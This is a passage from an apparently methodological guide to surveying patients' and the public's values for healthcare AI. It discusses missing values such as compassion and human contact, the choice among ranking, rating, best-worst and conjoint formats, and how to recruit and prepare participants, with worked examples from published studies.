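A list can also leave out values that patients hold, which better definitions won't fix. Macri and Roberts, two bioethics researchers in Toronto, summarised the values that patients express in research on AI in clinical care. Most of them match something among the twelve, such as privacy, safety, accountability or autonomy, but trust and compassion do not. They define compassion as sympathising with a patient's distress and working to relieve it, and they report that patients value empathy, human interaction and being treated as individuals. Their summary is good evidence that these values belong on a list, but it can't show where they would rank because it doesn't count how many patients expressed them.

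Antoniak and colleagues heard much the same from their participants. One said human connection was important and people should emphasise it, and another spoke of compassion, wisdom and experience as part of care. The researchers made "Hold onto the human" one of their nine guiding principles. But the survey did not list empathy or human contact as options, so neither appears in the chart. In Wales, too, people who could answer in their own words often raised the loss of person-centred care, which was not among the ten principles they ranked.

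Dignity is the closest item on the list to kindness, and some participants may have used it to mean that. But a chatbot could respect every human right and still answer a question about miscarriage in a cold, official tone.

Human contact also differs in kind from the twelve values, which all describe qualities a system should have and so assume that there will be a system. Someone who wants a midwife to answer her questions may not want the chatbot at all, and she can't express that by choosing from the list. The workshop participants all agreed that tools for maternal health should assist people and never act alone. "Human autonomy" doesn't cover this preference, because its definition concerns the choices people have, not whether a person or a machine provides their care.

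### Asking about missing values

The easiest remedy is an open question, like the optional box in the maternal health study. But participants reached that box after making their five choices, having just spent several minutes thinking in the researchers' terms. Asking people what they would want from such a system before showing them the list would give a better idea of what they had in mind. It would also take longer and might influence their choices, since people may look for the item closest to what they have just written.

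A more thorough approach builds the list from what participants say. Leimstädtner and colleagues did this in Germany when they redesigned the form on which hospital patients agree to share their medical data for research. They held three workshops in 2022 with five patient representatives and eleven patients from a hospital's psychosomatic unit, which treats physical symptoms linked to psychological distress. Participants first wrote down and discussed their values about sharing data. They then placed the values on a map of the people and organisations involved, and described how data sharing would work if it respected those values.

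The researchers derived three requirements from the workshops: transparency, autonomy and reflection. Reflection meant that patients should have time and help to think about the consequences before they decide, perhaps at a separate time from their treatment. None of the twelve values on the list covers this. Reflection could also matter in maternity care, where a woman may have to decide whether to consent to something during labour.

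This method also has limits. Each workshop took three hours, and sixteen people are too few to show how common a view is. The researchers also chose the headings for sorting what people said, and two of the three requirements, transparency and autonomy, have the same names as items in the AI guidelines. Patients may have talked about these themselves, or the researchers may have used terms they already had in mind. Including some of the patients' own phrases beside each heading would let readers judge. A few workshops can also supply the items for a larger survey, which can then show how many people choose each one.

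### Checking that people understand the words

Patients may misunderstand the word "values". In April 2023, Leimstädtner and colleagues showed a paper version of their new form to seven experts. The medical experts in particular worried that patients would take "value" to mean a measurement such as a blood value, and the group suggested "important aspects" instead. The study does not report any patient making this mistake, but pregnant women have a lot of blood tests, and the word is easy to avoid. "Which five of these matter most to you?" works just as well without it.

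The wording of a value can also make it too attractive. Leimstädtner and colleagues cite research on a common privacy questionnaire that found loaded words such as "autonomy" and "privacy" encourage people to give answers that make them look good. On a rating scale, that raises the scores. In a selection task, each person still picks five values, so an admirable word would draw choices away from a plain one. "Performance" sounds commercial and might be chosen more often if it were worded as "gives correct answers".

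The four pilots for the general survey identified two words that people did not know, but they were less suited to finding words that people misunderstood without realizing it. A participant can believe she understands "solidarity" while thinking of a trade union, her sisters or a tax on robots. Asking her to explain the word herself helps, and the pilots did invite comments, but a sorting test is stricter. The researcher describes a specific failure, such as the chatbot with the vague Spanish answers, and asks which value it violates. If 40 people split 15, 14 and 11 between fairness, inclusiveness and solidarity, they can't tell the three values apart, and the list needs fewer of them.

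The testers should resemble the people who will take the survey. Jakesch and colleagues ran their pilots on crowdsourcing platforms, where people do small paid tasks online and presumably read a lot of English on screens. When Leimstädtner and colleagues tried their finished form with twelve patients, one worried that some words would be too hard for people who spoke German as a second language. The Welsh team had two lay members and a panel of volunteers check the wording of its questionnaire, but did not try it on a small group first. The team also described the principles slightly differently to the public and to health professionals. That probably made the principles easier to understand, but a difference between the two groups' answers could come from the wording.

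For a pregnancy chatbot, a revised list could combine fairness, inclusiveness and solidarity in one item, such as "gives equally good help to people who are poor, speak little English or face discrimination". Autonomy could become "leaves decisions about my pregnancy to me", and dignity could become "takes what I say seriously". A new item could read "does not replace contact with a person who cares about me". Adding empathy, compassion and human contact as three separate items would repeat the problem of listing fairness, inclusiveness and solidarity separately.

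Results from a rewritten list are no longer comparable with earlier surveys that used the twelve values. A team that can recruit enough people could give a random half of them the original list and the other half the new one. If 25% choose fairness on the original list and 60% choose the combined item on the new one, the team can check how many people given the original list chose at least one of the three items that were combined. A figure near 60% would suggest that the original list had split one widely shared concern into three.

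## Choosing how people answer: selecting, ranking, rating or trading off

Once the list of values is ready, researchers have to decide what participants will do with it. Participants could choose any five values, rank the whole list, rate each value separately, divide points among the values, pick the most and least important from small groups, compare values in pairs, or choose between complete systems. The same person's priorities can look quite different under each format, so two surveys may disagree only because they used different tasks.

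### One participant, four formats

Suppose Ruth is pregnant and her clinic offers a chatbot. She cares a great deal about safety, nearly as much about privacy, and much less about performance. Fairness, dignity, transparency and human autonomy each matter to her a little, and about equally. She has nothing against the other five values on the maternal health list but wouldn't give anything up for them. Here is how she might answer in four formats.

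| Value | Choose five | Rank all twelve | Rate from 1 to 5 | Divide 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Chosen | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| Privacy | Chosen | 2 | 5 | 30 |
| Performance | Chosen | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Fairness | Chosen | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Dignity | Chosen | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Transparency | Not chosen | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | Not chosen | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Each of the other five | Not chosen | 8 to 12 | 3 | 0 |

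Choosing five values is quick, and Ruth needs no instructions. But her ticks imply that dignity matters as much as safety and more than transparency, and she doesn't believe either of those things. She had two ticks left for four values she likes equally, so she might have ticked a different two on another day.

A full ranking records that safety comes first and privacy second, but not that both are far ahead of performance, because it doesn't show the distance between ranks. Ruth also has to invent an order for the last nine values. Full ranking is the most demanding of the four tasks, since twelve values can be ordered in about 479 million ways. The sociologist Melvin Kohn used a shorter version, which *The Measurement of Values for Children* calls a reduced ranking. Parents picked the three most desirable of thirteen qualities in a child and the most desirable of those three, then the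 three least important and the least important of all. The other seven stayed in an unordered middle group.

Pruski and colleagues chose a full ranking for their Welsh survey to avoid ties and get results that people could act on. They accepted that a ranking can distort the answers of people who have no preference. The 31 respondents who opposed AI in healthcare ranked autonomy first and beneficence sixth, although beneficence came first overall. As with the ticks in the maternal health study, a low rank doesn't mean people thought the principle was unimportant.

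Ratings are easier because Ruth considers one value at a time. She can give values the same score when she sees no difference between them, and her threes show that she doesn't dismiss any value. But the scale ends at 5, so performance gets the same score as safety. It would also be hard to tell someone who gives everything high marks from someone who cares deeply about everything.

Dividing 100 points is the only one of the four formats that shows how far ahead safety and privacy are. A Dutch project, described in a later section, used the same idea with 100 dollars. But the arithmetic is burdensome with twelve values, and people are likely to use round numbers. Ruth's zeros also hide her mild approval of five values. Another woman who hardly cares what the chatbot does could divide her points the same way.

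In three of the four formats, Ruth's answers have a fixed total: five ticks, 100 points, or ranks that add up to 78. She therefore can't move one value up without moving another down. Psychologists call such answers ipsative, meaning that they show where a value stands among one person's own values. Ratings aren't ipsative, because Ruth could give all twelve values a five. The fixed total also complicates the analysis of rankings by creating a negative correlation between items, which Hino and Imai (2008), in *Ranking vs. Rating*, put at about −0.09 for twelve items. Touchstone Research's *Measuring Attribute Importance*, a market-research guide, makes a related distinction between comparative formats, in which people weigh items against each other, and non-comparative ones such as ratings.

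### Two surveys that used ratings

*Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics* (Lee, Yoo and Kim, 2025) reports a survey of 1,002 South Korean adults conducted in January 2023. Participants rated 17 principles for healthcare AI from 1 (very unimportant) to 10 (very important), and the researchers converted the scores to a 100-point scale. Privacy scored highest at 83.9 and safety second at 83.7, a gap too small to support any claim about which matters more. Inclusiveness, one of the lower-rated principles, still scored 76.6.

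Answers were more spread out when the survey asked about priorities for five particular uses, such as diagnosis and health advice. Across the five, safety averaged 14.2% and inclusiveness 1.4%. The article's discussion gives these figures as 71.0% and 7.0%, but those are sums of the five percentages, not the share of people who chose each value. The article also appears to be wrong in placing privacy second for treatment tools, with 12.9%. The totals add up only if that figure belongs to reliability and privacy got about 7%.

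Lee and colleagues interpret the low priority given to inclusiveness as a sign of unbalanced awareness, which education should correct. Their ratings suggest a milder interpretation, that people thought inclusiveness was important but put other principles first when they had to set priorities. The survey needed both ratings and priorities, because ratings alone would have hidden how rarely people gave inclusiveness priority, and priorities alone would have made them look indifferent to it.

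Isbanner, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2022) report the results of the Australian Values and Attitudes on AI survey (AVA-AI) in *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*. In March 2020, 4,448 people read about a machine that reads a medical test, makes a diagnosis and recommends treatment. They rated seven of its qualities from 1 ("extremely important") to 5 ("not at all important"). Accuracy was rated most important, with an average of 1.49. Human contact, which isn't on the maternal health list, tied for second with responsibility at 1.78, ahead of explanation (1.86), fairness (1.87) and reducing costs (2.30).

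About 2,000 of these people also rated the same qualities for a machine that decides how urgently a sick person needs care. Between 25% and 35% changed their rating, depending on the quality. For explanation, 34% changed, but the average moved by only 0.001 because about as many people raised their rating as lowered it. They may have had good reasons to value explanation more in one case than the other, or they may have answered a bit carelessly. Either way, a stable average doesn't show that individuals have stable views.

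The Australian survey ended with a trade-off on a five-point scale, with quicker, more convenient and more accurate services at one end and more human contact and discretion at the other. Of the respondents, 52% chose the human end, 20.3% the machine end and 27.7% the middle. According to the abstract, four in five Australians valued human contact and discretion more, but that is true only if everyone in the middle counts as agreeing. The question also combines several qualities, so a woman who would happily wait longer to speak to a midwife, but would not accept a less accurate diagnosis, has no good place on the scale.

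### The dispute over ratings and rankings

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether to use ratings or rankings, partly because they define values differently. *Two of a kind* (Moors, Vriens and colleagues, 2016) traces the disagreement to two definitions. The first treats a value as an idea of what is desirable. A person can hold many such values strongly, so ratings are the natural measure. The second, Rokeach's, treats a value as a preference for one way of living over its opposite, so people have to choose and rankings fit better.

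Both questions are useful for health software. A regulator who sets minimum standards needs to know whether patients consider privacy important at all. A developer who can add only one more feature needs to know what patients would put first.

Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared ranking and rating with data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. They found that the two formats gave similar orders for the whole sample but a different structure among individuals' answers. *The Measurement of Values for Children* reports the same experiment in detail. Interviewers used Kohn's reduced ranking with some randomly chosen people and five-point ratings with others. Among the 973 parents, honesty came first and acting as a boy or girl should came last in both formats. The correlation between the two orders was 0.966, where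 1 would mean they were identical.

However, the relationships between the values differed between the two methods. In the rankings, parents who favoured self-direction, such as good judgement and curiosity, tended to put obedience and good manners low. In the ratings, parents who scored self-direction highly tended to score obedience highly too, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two groups of qualities. A researcher using only one method would therefore conclude either that the two kinds of value compete or that they go together, depending on the method.

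The report explains this by noting that some people give high ratings to everything, which pushes all the correlations up. It also offers a reason to prefer rankings. Parents' occupation, education, income, race and religion accounted for 44% of the variation between self-direction and obedience in the rankings, but only 27% in the ratings. This matters for studying how social position shapes parents' values, but is less relevant to a hospital that wants to know what its patients expect from a chatbot.

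Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, returned to the 1980 data with a sample of 466 adults. When they removed people who had rated all the qualities as highly and equally desirable, the remaining ratings gave results much like those from rankings. They concluded that ranking may be the better method. Hino and Imai report that about 10% of the raters had made no distinction among the thirteen qualities, and they object to removing these people. Some people may think hard and still find everything equally important, so dropping them discards sincere answers.

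Hino and Imai's own experiment is a reason to be careful with rankings too. They studied a theory, based on evidence from rankings, that wanting order and a strong economy is the opposite of wanting free speech and more say in government. In a 2007 Japanese survey, they randomly assigned people to rank or rate the same twelve national goals, then corrected statistically for the biases of each format. The two sets of goals were positively correlated in both groups, which suggests that the ranking task created much of the apparent opposition. If a ranking of AI values seems to show that patients who want privacy don't want performance, the format may be partly responsible.

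Moors and colleagues had 5,492 members of a Dutch panel judge 17 aspects of a job twice, at least two months apart. Some ranked both times, some rated both times, and the rest switched formats. People ranked by picking their top three in order and then the least important. Of the people whose first ratings showed they cared most about the content of their work, about 71% fell into the same group when they later ranked. The figure was 79% for people who ranked twice and 62% for people who rated twice. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the analysis sorted rankings into three groups and ratings into four, but people's preferences stayed broadly consistent when the format changed.

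Between 10% and 13% of the Dutch raters hardly distinguished among the 17 aspects. When those who switched had to rank, they spread across the three groups in about the same proportions as everyone else. We can't tell from the proportions whether they had ordinary preferences that they hadn't bothered to express in the ratings or ranked more or less arbitrarily.

These studies suggest that ranking and rating usually place the same values near the top and bottom for a whole group. The choice of method matters more for claims about individuals, how far apart values are, or which values go together.

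Researchers can also combine ranking and rating. Moors and colleagues cite one study in which ratings were consistently lower when people ranked first, and another in which ranking first produced better-separated ratings and made both tasks more reliable. People may not need to rank the whole list. In experiments with mail surveys of the general public, people who picked only their most and least important values before rating them all spread their scores more than people who only rated. Schwartz's survey already works this way, using two anchors. For a pregnancy chatbot, this approach would add two questions to the ratings and still allow ties.

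### Comparing a few values at a time

Best-worst scaling breaks a long list into small choices. Each screen shows perhaps four values, and the participant picks the most and the least important. Jacoby's test of political values used a small version of this method. With twelve values, nine screens of four are enough to show each value three times. Each screen gives five of the six possible comparisons, because the value picked as most important ranks above the other three, and the two values not picked rank above the least important.

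The simplest score is the number of times a person picks a value as best minus the number of times they pick it as worst. Ruth would pick safety as best every time it appeared, for a score of +3. She would pick privacy as best except when safety was on the same screen. The many values in the middle would score around zero, and she would never have to rank them all.

Orme (2018), in *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, claims that the method separates items better than rating them or dividing points among them, and with fewer respondents. Orme works for Sawtooth Software, which sells software for such surveys, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. The method is also repetitive, and it still measures only relative importance, so someone who considers all twelve values essential can give the same answers as someone who thinks none of them matters. Orme's remedy is an "anchored"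 version, which adds a threshold between important and unimportant.

In paired comparison, people choose between two values at a time. The method came from psychophysics, the study of how people judge physical sensations. Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* applied it to social questions in the 1920s. Each question is easy, but twelve values make 66 pairs. With answers to all of them, researchers can check whether each person's choices form a consistent order, as in Jacoby's test. Ranking doesn't allow this check because it forces everyone to produce a consistent order.

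A scaled paired comparison asks people which of two values is more important and by how much. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) tested the method in a survey experiment about liberal democracy. It took longer than rating scales, but its measures were more reliable and better matched theoretical predictions. To shorten the task, researchers can give each person only some of the pairs. If 330 people each judge 12 of 66 pairs, every pair can still get 60 judgements. The method looks promising for long lists of popular values, though the experiment compared it with ratings and dealt with a subject far from health software.

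These pairs are abstract, so a participant choosing between privacy and safety isn't told what the system would do or what anyone would lose. In a conflict task, the researcher instead describes a system that can't fully serve both values, and the participant says which should take priority.

### Choosing between complete systems

Choice-based conjoint analysis measures people's values indirectly. Participants see several descriptions of a system, each with a different mix of features, and choose the one they prefer. After many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much each feature added to or took away from a system's appeal, and these estimates are called utilities.

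Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) used this method in Singapore for *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, with a questionnaire adapted from a Danish survey. Between August and October 2023, 596 people imagined going into hospital and repeatedly chose one of three AI systems to help with their diagnosis or treatment. The systems varied in six ways.

| Attribute | Levels offered | Relative importance |
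|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The doctor is responsible; the AI system is responsible | 31.5% |
| Explainability | Like a doctor's suggestion; not like a doctor's; not at all | 27.7% |
| Discrimination | Tested for unfair discrimination; not tested | 15.9% |
| Severity | Minor illness only; minor and severe illness | About 11% |
| Quality | Much better than a doctor; somewhat better; as good | About 9% |
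| Decision | Suggests a diagnosis; suggests a treatment | About 5% |

To calculate each attribute's importance, the researchers took the difference in utility between its most and least attractive levels and divided it by the sum of the differences for all six attributes. The 31.5% for responsibility is its share of that sum, not the share of people who chose it. An attribute's importance therefore depends on how far apart its levels are.

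The lowest quality offered in Singapore was "as good as a doctor's". Suppose, with invented numbers, that quality has a range of 1, responsibility a range of 3 and the other four attributes a combined range of 6. Quality then has 10% of the importance and responsibility 30%. If the choices also included a system that made many more mistakes than a doctor, and people disliked it enough to widen the range for quality from 1 to 5, the total would rise from 10 to 14. Quality would then have 36% of the importance and responsibility 21%, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

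Toh and colleagues conclude that outperforming doctors is desirable but that explainability, human oversight and fairness are more important. The choices support this only for systems that are already at least as accurate as doctors, so they don't show that patients would accept more wrong diagnoses in exchange for better explanations. Toh and colleagues cite an American study in which people put accuracy first when they had to trade it against interpretability.

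Toh and colleagues also found that responsibility had the highest importance, but the single most attractive feature was an AI whose suggestions someone could explain like a doctor's. Both can be true because importance is based on the range of utilities within an attribute, and conjoint software usually sets the average of those utilities to zero. With a range of 3, the two levels of responsibility would get +1.5 and −1.5. The three levels of explainability might get +1.7, −0.7 and −1.0, which gives a higher best score but a smaller range of 2.7. Their inference that people preferred explainability to a doctor's responsibility is therefore risky.

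Conjoint choices are more like real decisions than ticking abstract nouns is, but they are tiring. Toh and colleagues warn that people may simplify the task, such as by looking at only one feature, and that hypothetical choices may differ from real ones. King (2024), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reports a lot of measurement error in such answers, based on at least 13 surveys and 9,472 respondents. King advises survey designers to add one question, such as a repeat of an earlier choice, to estimate how reliably people answer and correct the results.

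### Length, order and the right not to choose

Longer lists make every comparative format harder, mostly because of the items in the middle. Moors and colleagues cite studies in which rankings and ratings agreed about the most and least important items but differed on those of moderate importance. A team with a long list can ask for only the top three and the least important, as Moors and colleagues did with 17 items. If it wants a complete order, it should probably cut the list to about five, the number the Welsh survey's advisers preferred. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating the same items.

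The order of the list can also change the result. In the Dutch study, items at the start of the list had an advantage when people ranked them but not when they rated them. Choosing five items from a visible list is more like ranking than rating, so early items could have an advantage there too. In the maternal health study, solidarity was last both on the list and in the results, but order can't explain everything, because sustainability was third on the list and did almost as badly.

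Some people rank items without weighing them. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* warns that some people give rankings that follow a visual pattern, such as straight down the list. If 20 out of 100 people rank straight down the same list, the first value gets 20 first places that don't reflect their preferences. If each participant sees the twelve values in a random order, each value gets fewer than two of those first places on average. Both the Welsh and the Australian surveys used random orders.

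Shuffling makes careless answers fairer but leaves them in the data, where they pull all the values towards the middle. Atsusaka and Kim developed statistical methods to deal with them. A survey can also include a ranking with a known right answer, such as putting four numbers in order of size, to estimate how many people are answering at random.

Participants also need a way to say they can't choose. The Welsh survey asked whether people would rather an AI mistakenly recommend a treatment or mistakenly fail to recommend one, and most answered "I do not know". Without that option, the researchers would have reported a preference that most respondents didn't have.

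The maternal health survey could have asked for "up to five" values, with separate boxes for "all of these are essential" and "I can't choose between them". A ranking can allow ties. A choice between three systems can include "none of these", which would suit a woman who wants a midwife and no software. These options also make it easy to avoid a difficult question. Researchers can address this by asking people to choose first and then asking whether they really had a preference, which records both answers.

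The best format depends on what the researchers need to find out.

| Purpose | Format | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Find the values that most people put among their top few, in a few minutes | Choose up to five | Shuffle the list and don't read the tallest bar as everyone's first priority |
| Find out whether people consider any value unimportant | Separate ratings | Ask for the most and least important first, to reduce bunching |
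| Learn each person's order for a short list | Full ranking of about five values | Allow ties |
| Learn how far apart a few values are for each person | Divide 100 points | Keep the list short and let the software add up the points |
| Put a long list in order for a whole group | Best-worst scaling | Add a question about which values matter at all |
| Check whether individuals have a consistent order | Paired comparison | Give each person only some of the pairs if the list is long |
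| Choose between designs that developers could really build | Choice-based conjoint analysis | Offer realistic levels, including bad ones, and "none of these" |
| Decide which value should win in a particular system | Conflict task | Describe what each choice would cost and whom it would affect |

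## Choosing and preparing the participants

Whom researchers recruit and what they tell participants beforehand can both change which values rank highest.

### Three samples and one list

Jakesch and colleagues gave the same choose-five task, about AI systems in general, to three samples of Americans. The first matched the national population. The second consisted of crowdworkers, who had probably helped to train AI models, for example by labelling data. The third consisted of practitioners, people who said their work involved AI.

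| Sample | Recruited | Kept | Route | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 743 | 516 | Survey company Qualtrics, matched to the census by gender, age, race, region and income | Through Qualtrics |
| Crowdworkers | 755 | 607 | Clickworker, a website for paid tasks | $2.80 for about 8 minutes |
| AI practitioners | 175 | 140 | 156 from an open call on Twitter, 19 from mailing lists at a large technology company | A raffle for five $50 vouchers |

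The numbers fell because the researchers removed anyone who failed more than one of four attention checks. This removed 31% of the public sample but only about 20% of each of the others. The full public sample of 743 matched the census, but the 516 who stayed may match it less well. The checks also tested whether people had understood descriptions of AI systems, so some who failed may have been slow readers rather than careless ones. A health language system has to serve slow readers too, so a team that uses such checks should compare the people it removes with the people it keeps.

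In the public sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Those four values took more than half of all the choices, and on average less than 31% of the sample chose each of the other eight. The crowdworkers chose accountability less often but otherwise answered much like the public. The practitioners spread their choices more evenly, choosing fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

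Practitioners apparently gave fairness a higher place within the list of values than the public did, but considered the list as a whole less important. When participants rated seven of the values separately, practitioners gave most of them lower ratings than the public did. Once the analysis took account of differences such as gender and politics, practitioners rated even fairness slightly lower.

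Recruitment may also have affected the survey result. Nearly nine in ten of the practitioners answered a call on Twitter, and people who respond to such a call are probably more interested in AI ethics than colleagues who ignore it. The workshop participants in the maternal health study had also accepted an open invitation, and they differed from the paid online cohorts in a similar way. Both the AI professionals and the community health workers had volunteered for something they presumably cared about. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to check how people were recruited before attributing a difference to their jobs.

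### Gender, race, politics and discrimination

Women gave all seven values higher ratings than men did. Black respondents rated privacy, safety, performance and fairness higher than white respondents did. These differences are statistically clear but small. The ratings appear to run from 0 to 1 in the analysis, so the largest difference, 0.08, is about a third of a step on the five-point scale. All the factors Jakesch and colleagues measured, including age, education, politics and the type of system, together explained 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings. Gender and race are therefore poor predictors of how a particular person will rate these values.

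Political leaning was more clearly linked to fairness. Liberal respondents were 10% more likely than conservatives to include it among their five. The researchers were surprised that people who reported experiencing discrimination did not rate fairness higher than others did. These respondents were more likely to put fairness ahead of privacy when the two conflicted, but not ahead of performance.

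One possible explanation is that the analysis estimated the effects of race and reported discrimination separately, so it would attribute to race any experience that Black respondents share but the survey's question about discrimination missed. Another is that "fairness" has become a political word that liberals like more than conservatives do, regardless of their own experiences. Either way, a team can't assume that patients who have suffered discrimination will choose fairness, or that few of its participants have suffered discrimination if few choose fairness.

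These results also bear on the common proposal that AI companies should hire more varied staff to bring their values closer to the public's. Women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the public sample, while Black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that these gaps explain about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Politics explains about 27% of their different view of fairness, since 52% of practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain if the two groups had the same make-up. Only three of the 140 practitioners were Black, too few to show what Black practitioners in general think.

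### Supporters and sceptics in Wales

The Welsh survey by Pruski and colleagues shows a division that demographic questions would have missed. It was open online from December 2024 to March 2025 to anyone aged 16 or over living in Wales, and to registered health professionals there who help decide on treatment. Each person ranked ten ethical principles for AI in healthcare, 179 as members of the public and 130 as professionals.

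The public and the professionals largely agreed. Both groups ranked beneficence first and non-maleficence second, followed by autonomy and responsibility. Both ranked solidarity second from last and environmental impact last. Transparency and fairness, the principles that appear most often in the published guidelines, were not in either group's top four.

People's general attitude to AI in healthcare made more difference. There were 209 supporters, 69 people who were uncertain and 31 who were opposed. The opponents ranked autonomy first and beneficence sixth, and they ranked dignity and responsibility higher than respondents as a whole did. Only eight opponents were professionals, so one of those eight changing their mind would shift the figures for opposed professionals by an eighth.

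With so few sceptics, the overall ranking mostly reflects what supporters think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 31 sceptics gave beneficence an average rank of 5.5 and autonomy 2.0, while the other 278 people gave beneficence 2.8 and autonomy 3.6. The overall averages are about 3.1 for beneficence and 3.4 for autonomy, so beneficence comes first. If sceptics had made up a quarter of the sample instead of a tenth, the averages would be about 3.5 and 3.2, and autonomy would come first.

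It therefore matters whether a tenth is the right proportion. Pruski and colleagues used a convenience sample, taking whoever responded to their posters, social media posts and messages. They and their advisers suggest that some sceptics may have stayed away because they avoid digital technology and never saw the link, felt they knew too little, or suspected that taking part would lend support to conclusions they rejected. But sceptics may also be uncommon. In Wales 13% of the public respondents were opposed, close to the 13.4% who opposed the development of AI in the Australian survey of 2020.

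Balancing the sample by age, sex and ethnicity would probably not have fixed a shortage of sceptics. The researchers found no significant differences between supporters and sceptics on any of the three, although with 31 sceptics they could have detected only large differences. A more direct method is to ask people about their attitude first and recruit to a target mix. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, did this to choose 36 people for two citizens' juries in England. A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence about a public question for several days, discuss it and vote. Applicants said how comfortable they were with fully automated decisions, and the organisers aimed for the same mix of answers as in a survey of 2,074 adults. In both the juries and the survey, 64% were not very or not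 at all comfortable.

### Where to find people, and what to offer them

A paid online panel is the fastest source of participants. Crowdworkers resembled the public in the 2022 survey, which suggests that such panels give a fair idea of which values are popular in general. They are less useful for studying a small group, such as women who recently gave birth and speak little English, because few of its members will be on the panel. Participants' identities are also hard to check. For example, the maternal health study recruited its birthing cohort on a panel, and three members were apparently over 65.

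Community organisations can reach people who would never join a panel, and participants may speak more freely to someone they already trust. But an organisation's contacts tend to share its concerns. A team that can afford it should recruit through both panels and community organisations, report the two groups' results separately, and ask both groups some of the same background questions so that readers can see how they differ.

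Hospitals can more easily ask their own patient council, a standing group of patients and relatives who advise them. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* reports on 21 members of such councils, of whom 20 were white and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree. They agreed strongly that hospitals should tell all patients how they use AI (an average of 4.48 out of 5) but were neutral about whether patients need a way to opt out (3.33). But in Wales, most respondents said that patients should be able to refuse AI in their care. The questions and settings differed, and strong disagreement can also produce an average near the middle. Still, a hospital that asked only these council members might have decided that an opt-out was unnecessary.

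Recruiting in the clinic reaches current patients. Buhr, Blaikie and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, invited patients at a German university hospital's ear, nose and throat department between August and November 2025. 123 took part and 19 refused, a participation rate of 87%. This rate can't be calculated for an open link like the Welsh one, because nobody knows how many people saw it. But patients recruited in a clinic may not feel free to criticise the hospital treating them. Anonymous forms, which the German team used, help with this.

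Neither the Welsh nor the German team paid participants. Pruski and colleagues say that payment and a more deliberate choice of participants might have overcome some weaknesses of their sample, but they lacked the money. The English juries paid each person £500 for five days, plus £25 for expenses, and 451 people applied for the 36 places. Few people with hourly jobs or small children could give up a week unpaid, so payment changes who can take part as well as how many apply. A short phone call can catch some of the people who claim experience they don't have in order to be paid, and the jury organisers interviewed everyone on their shortlist.

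The Welsh study offered its questionnaire in English and Welsh from the same link, and all 309 people answered in English. This is weak evidence that translation is unnecessary, since most Welsh speakers also read English comfortably. The team also advertised in Polish on social media, but the questionnaire wasn't available in Polish, so people who read only Polish couldn't take part. For a pregnancy chatbot in a clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients, researchers would need a Spanish questionnaire, Spanish-speaking staff to answer questions, and a fresh check that people understand the value words, because "dignity" and "solidarity" may have different associations even when translated correctly.

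An online survey about a chatbot leaves out people without internet access, who couldn't use the chatbot either and may lose most if a clinic replaces its telephone line with one. In the UK in 2019, 47% of people aged 75 and over used the internet, compared with 91% of the whole population. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that recruiting through websites may have missed some of the oldest people. In Wales, four of the 179 public respondents were 75 or over, about 2%, compared with about 12% of the population. Buhr and colleagues offered a paper form as well as a web form, and 37% of their participants were over 60. An interviewer can also ask the questions by phone, but twelve definitions are too many to remember. It would help to post a printed card beforehand, or to read out three or four values at a time and ask which are the most and least important.

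"Patients" may include a teenager in her first pregnancy, a woman who has lost two pregnancies, and a man whose wife is in labour. Buhr and colleagues planned from the start to compare patients with and without cancer. They found no significant difference in how the two groups viewed language models, but only 20 participants had cancer, which the team says was too few to support a strong conclusion.

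A team should decide which groups it needs to compare and then recruit enough people in each, even if some groups are rare. Suppose one patient in ten at a clinic speaks little English. A sample of 100 that mirrors the clinic would include only about ten such people. Recruiting 120 fluent speakers and 40 people who speak little English allows a much better comparison, but the smaller group is then overrepresented in the total. If 30% of the fluent speakers and 80% of the others choose inclusiveness, the raw total is 42.5%. Weighting each group by its share of the clinic's patients corrects this to 35%. The team should report both group figures beside the total, because the total alone doesn't show that most patients who speak little English choose inclusiveness.

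Such corrections can also introduce problems. Almost half the public respondents in Wales came from the Cardiff area, which has about 16% of the population. Pruski and colleagues did not give those answers less weight. Doing so would have reduced the influence of people from ethnic minorities, whom research often neglects, because 22 of the 30 ethnic minority respondents lived in that area.

Participants may also have more than one role. A nurse who has recently given birth, for example, could answer as a clinician or as a mother. The Welsh questionnaire made people choose one role, and some complained. Organisers can state in the invitation which role someone should answer in, and include a question at the end to record the other.

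### What participants learn before they answer

Most people need some preparation before they can say anything useful about a technology they haven't encountered, but whatever helps them understand the question may also push them towards an answer.

The lightest way to prepare participants is to give them a vignette, a short description of an imaginary system in use. Everyone then has the same example, but its details can influence their choices. A story about a missed complication will probably lead more people to choose safety, while one about a leaked message will probably lead more to choose privacy. Participants may also answer with a different system in mind. The survey in Wales described a system that would use patients' reports of their own health to predict how a treatment would turn out. Respondents read this before they started and again after the background questions, but some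 still wrote about chatbots. A final question asking participants what kind of system they had in mind would show how often this happens. Jakesch and colleagues avoided the problem in their selection task by having people choose their five values before they read about any particular system.

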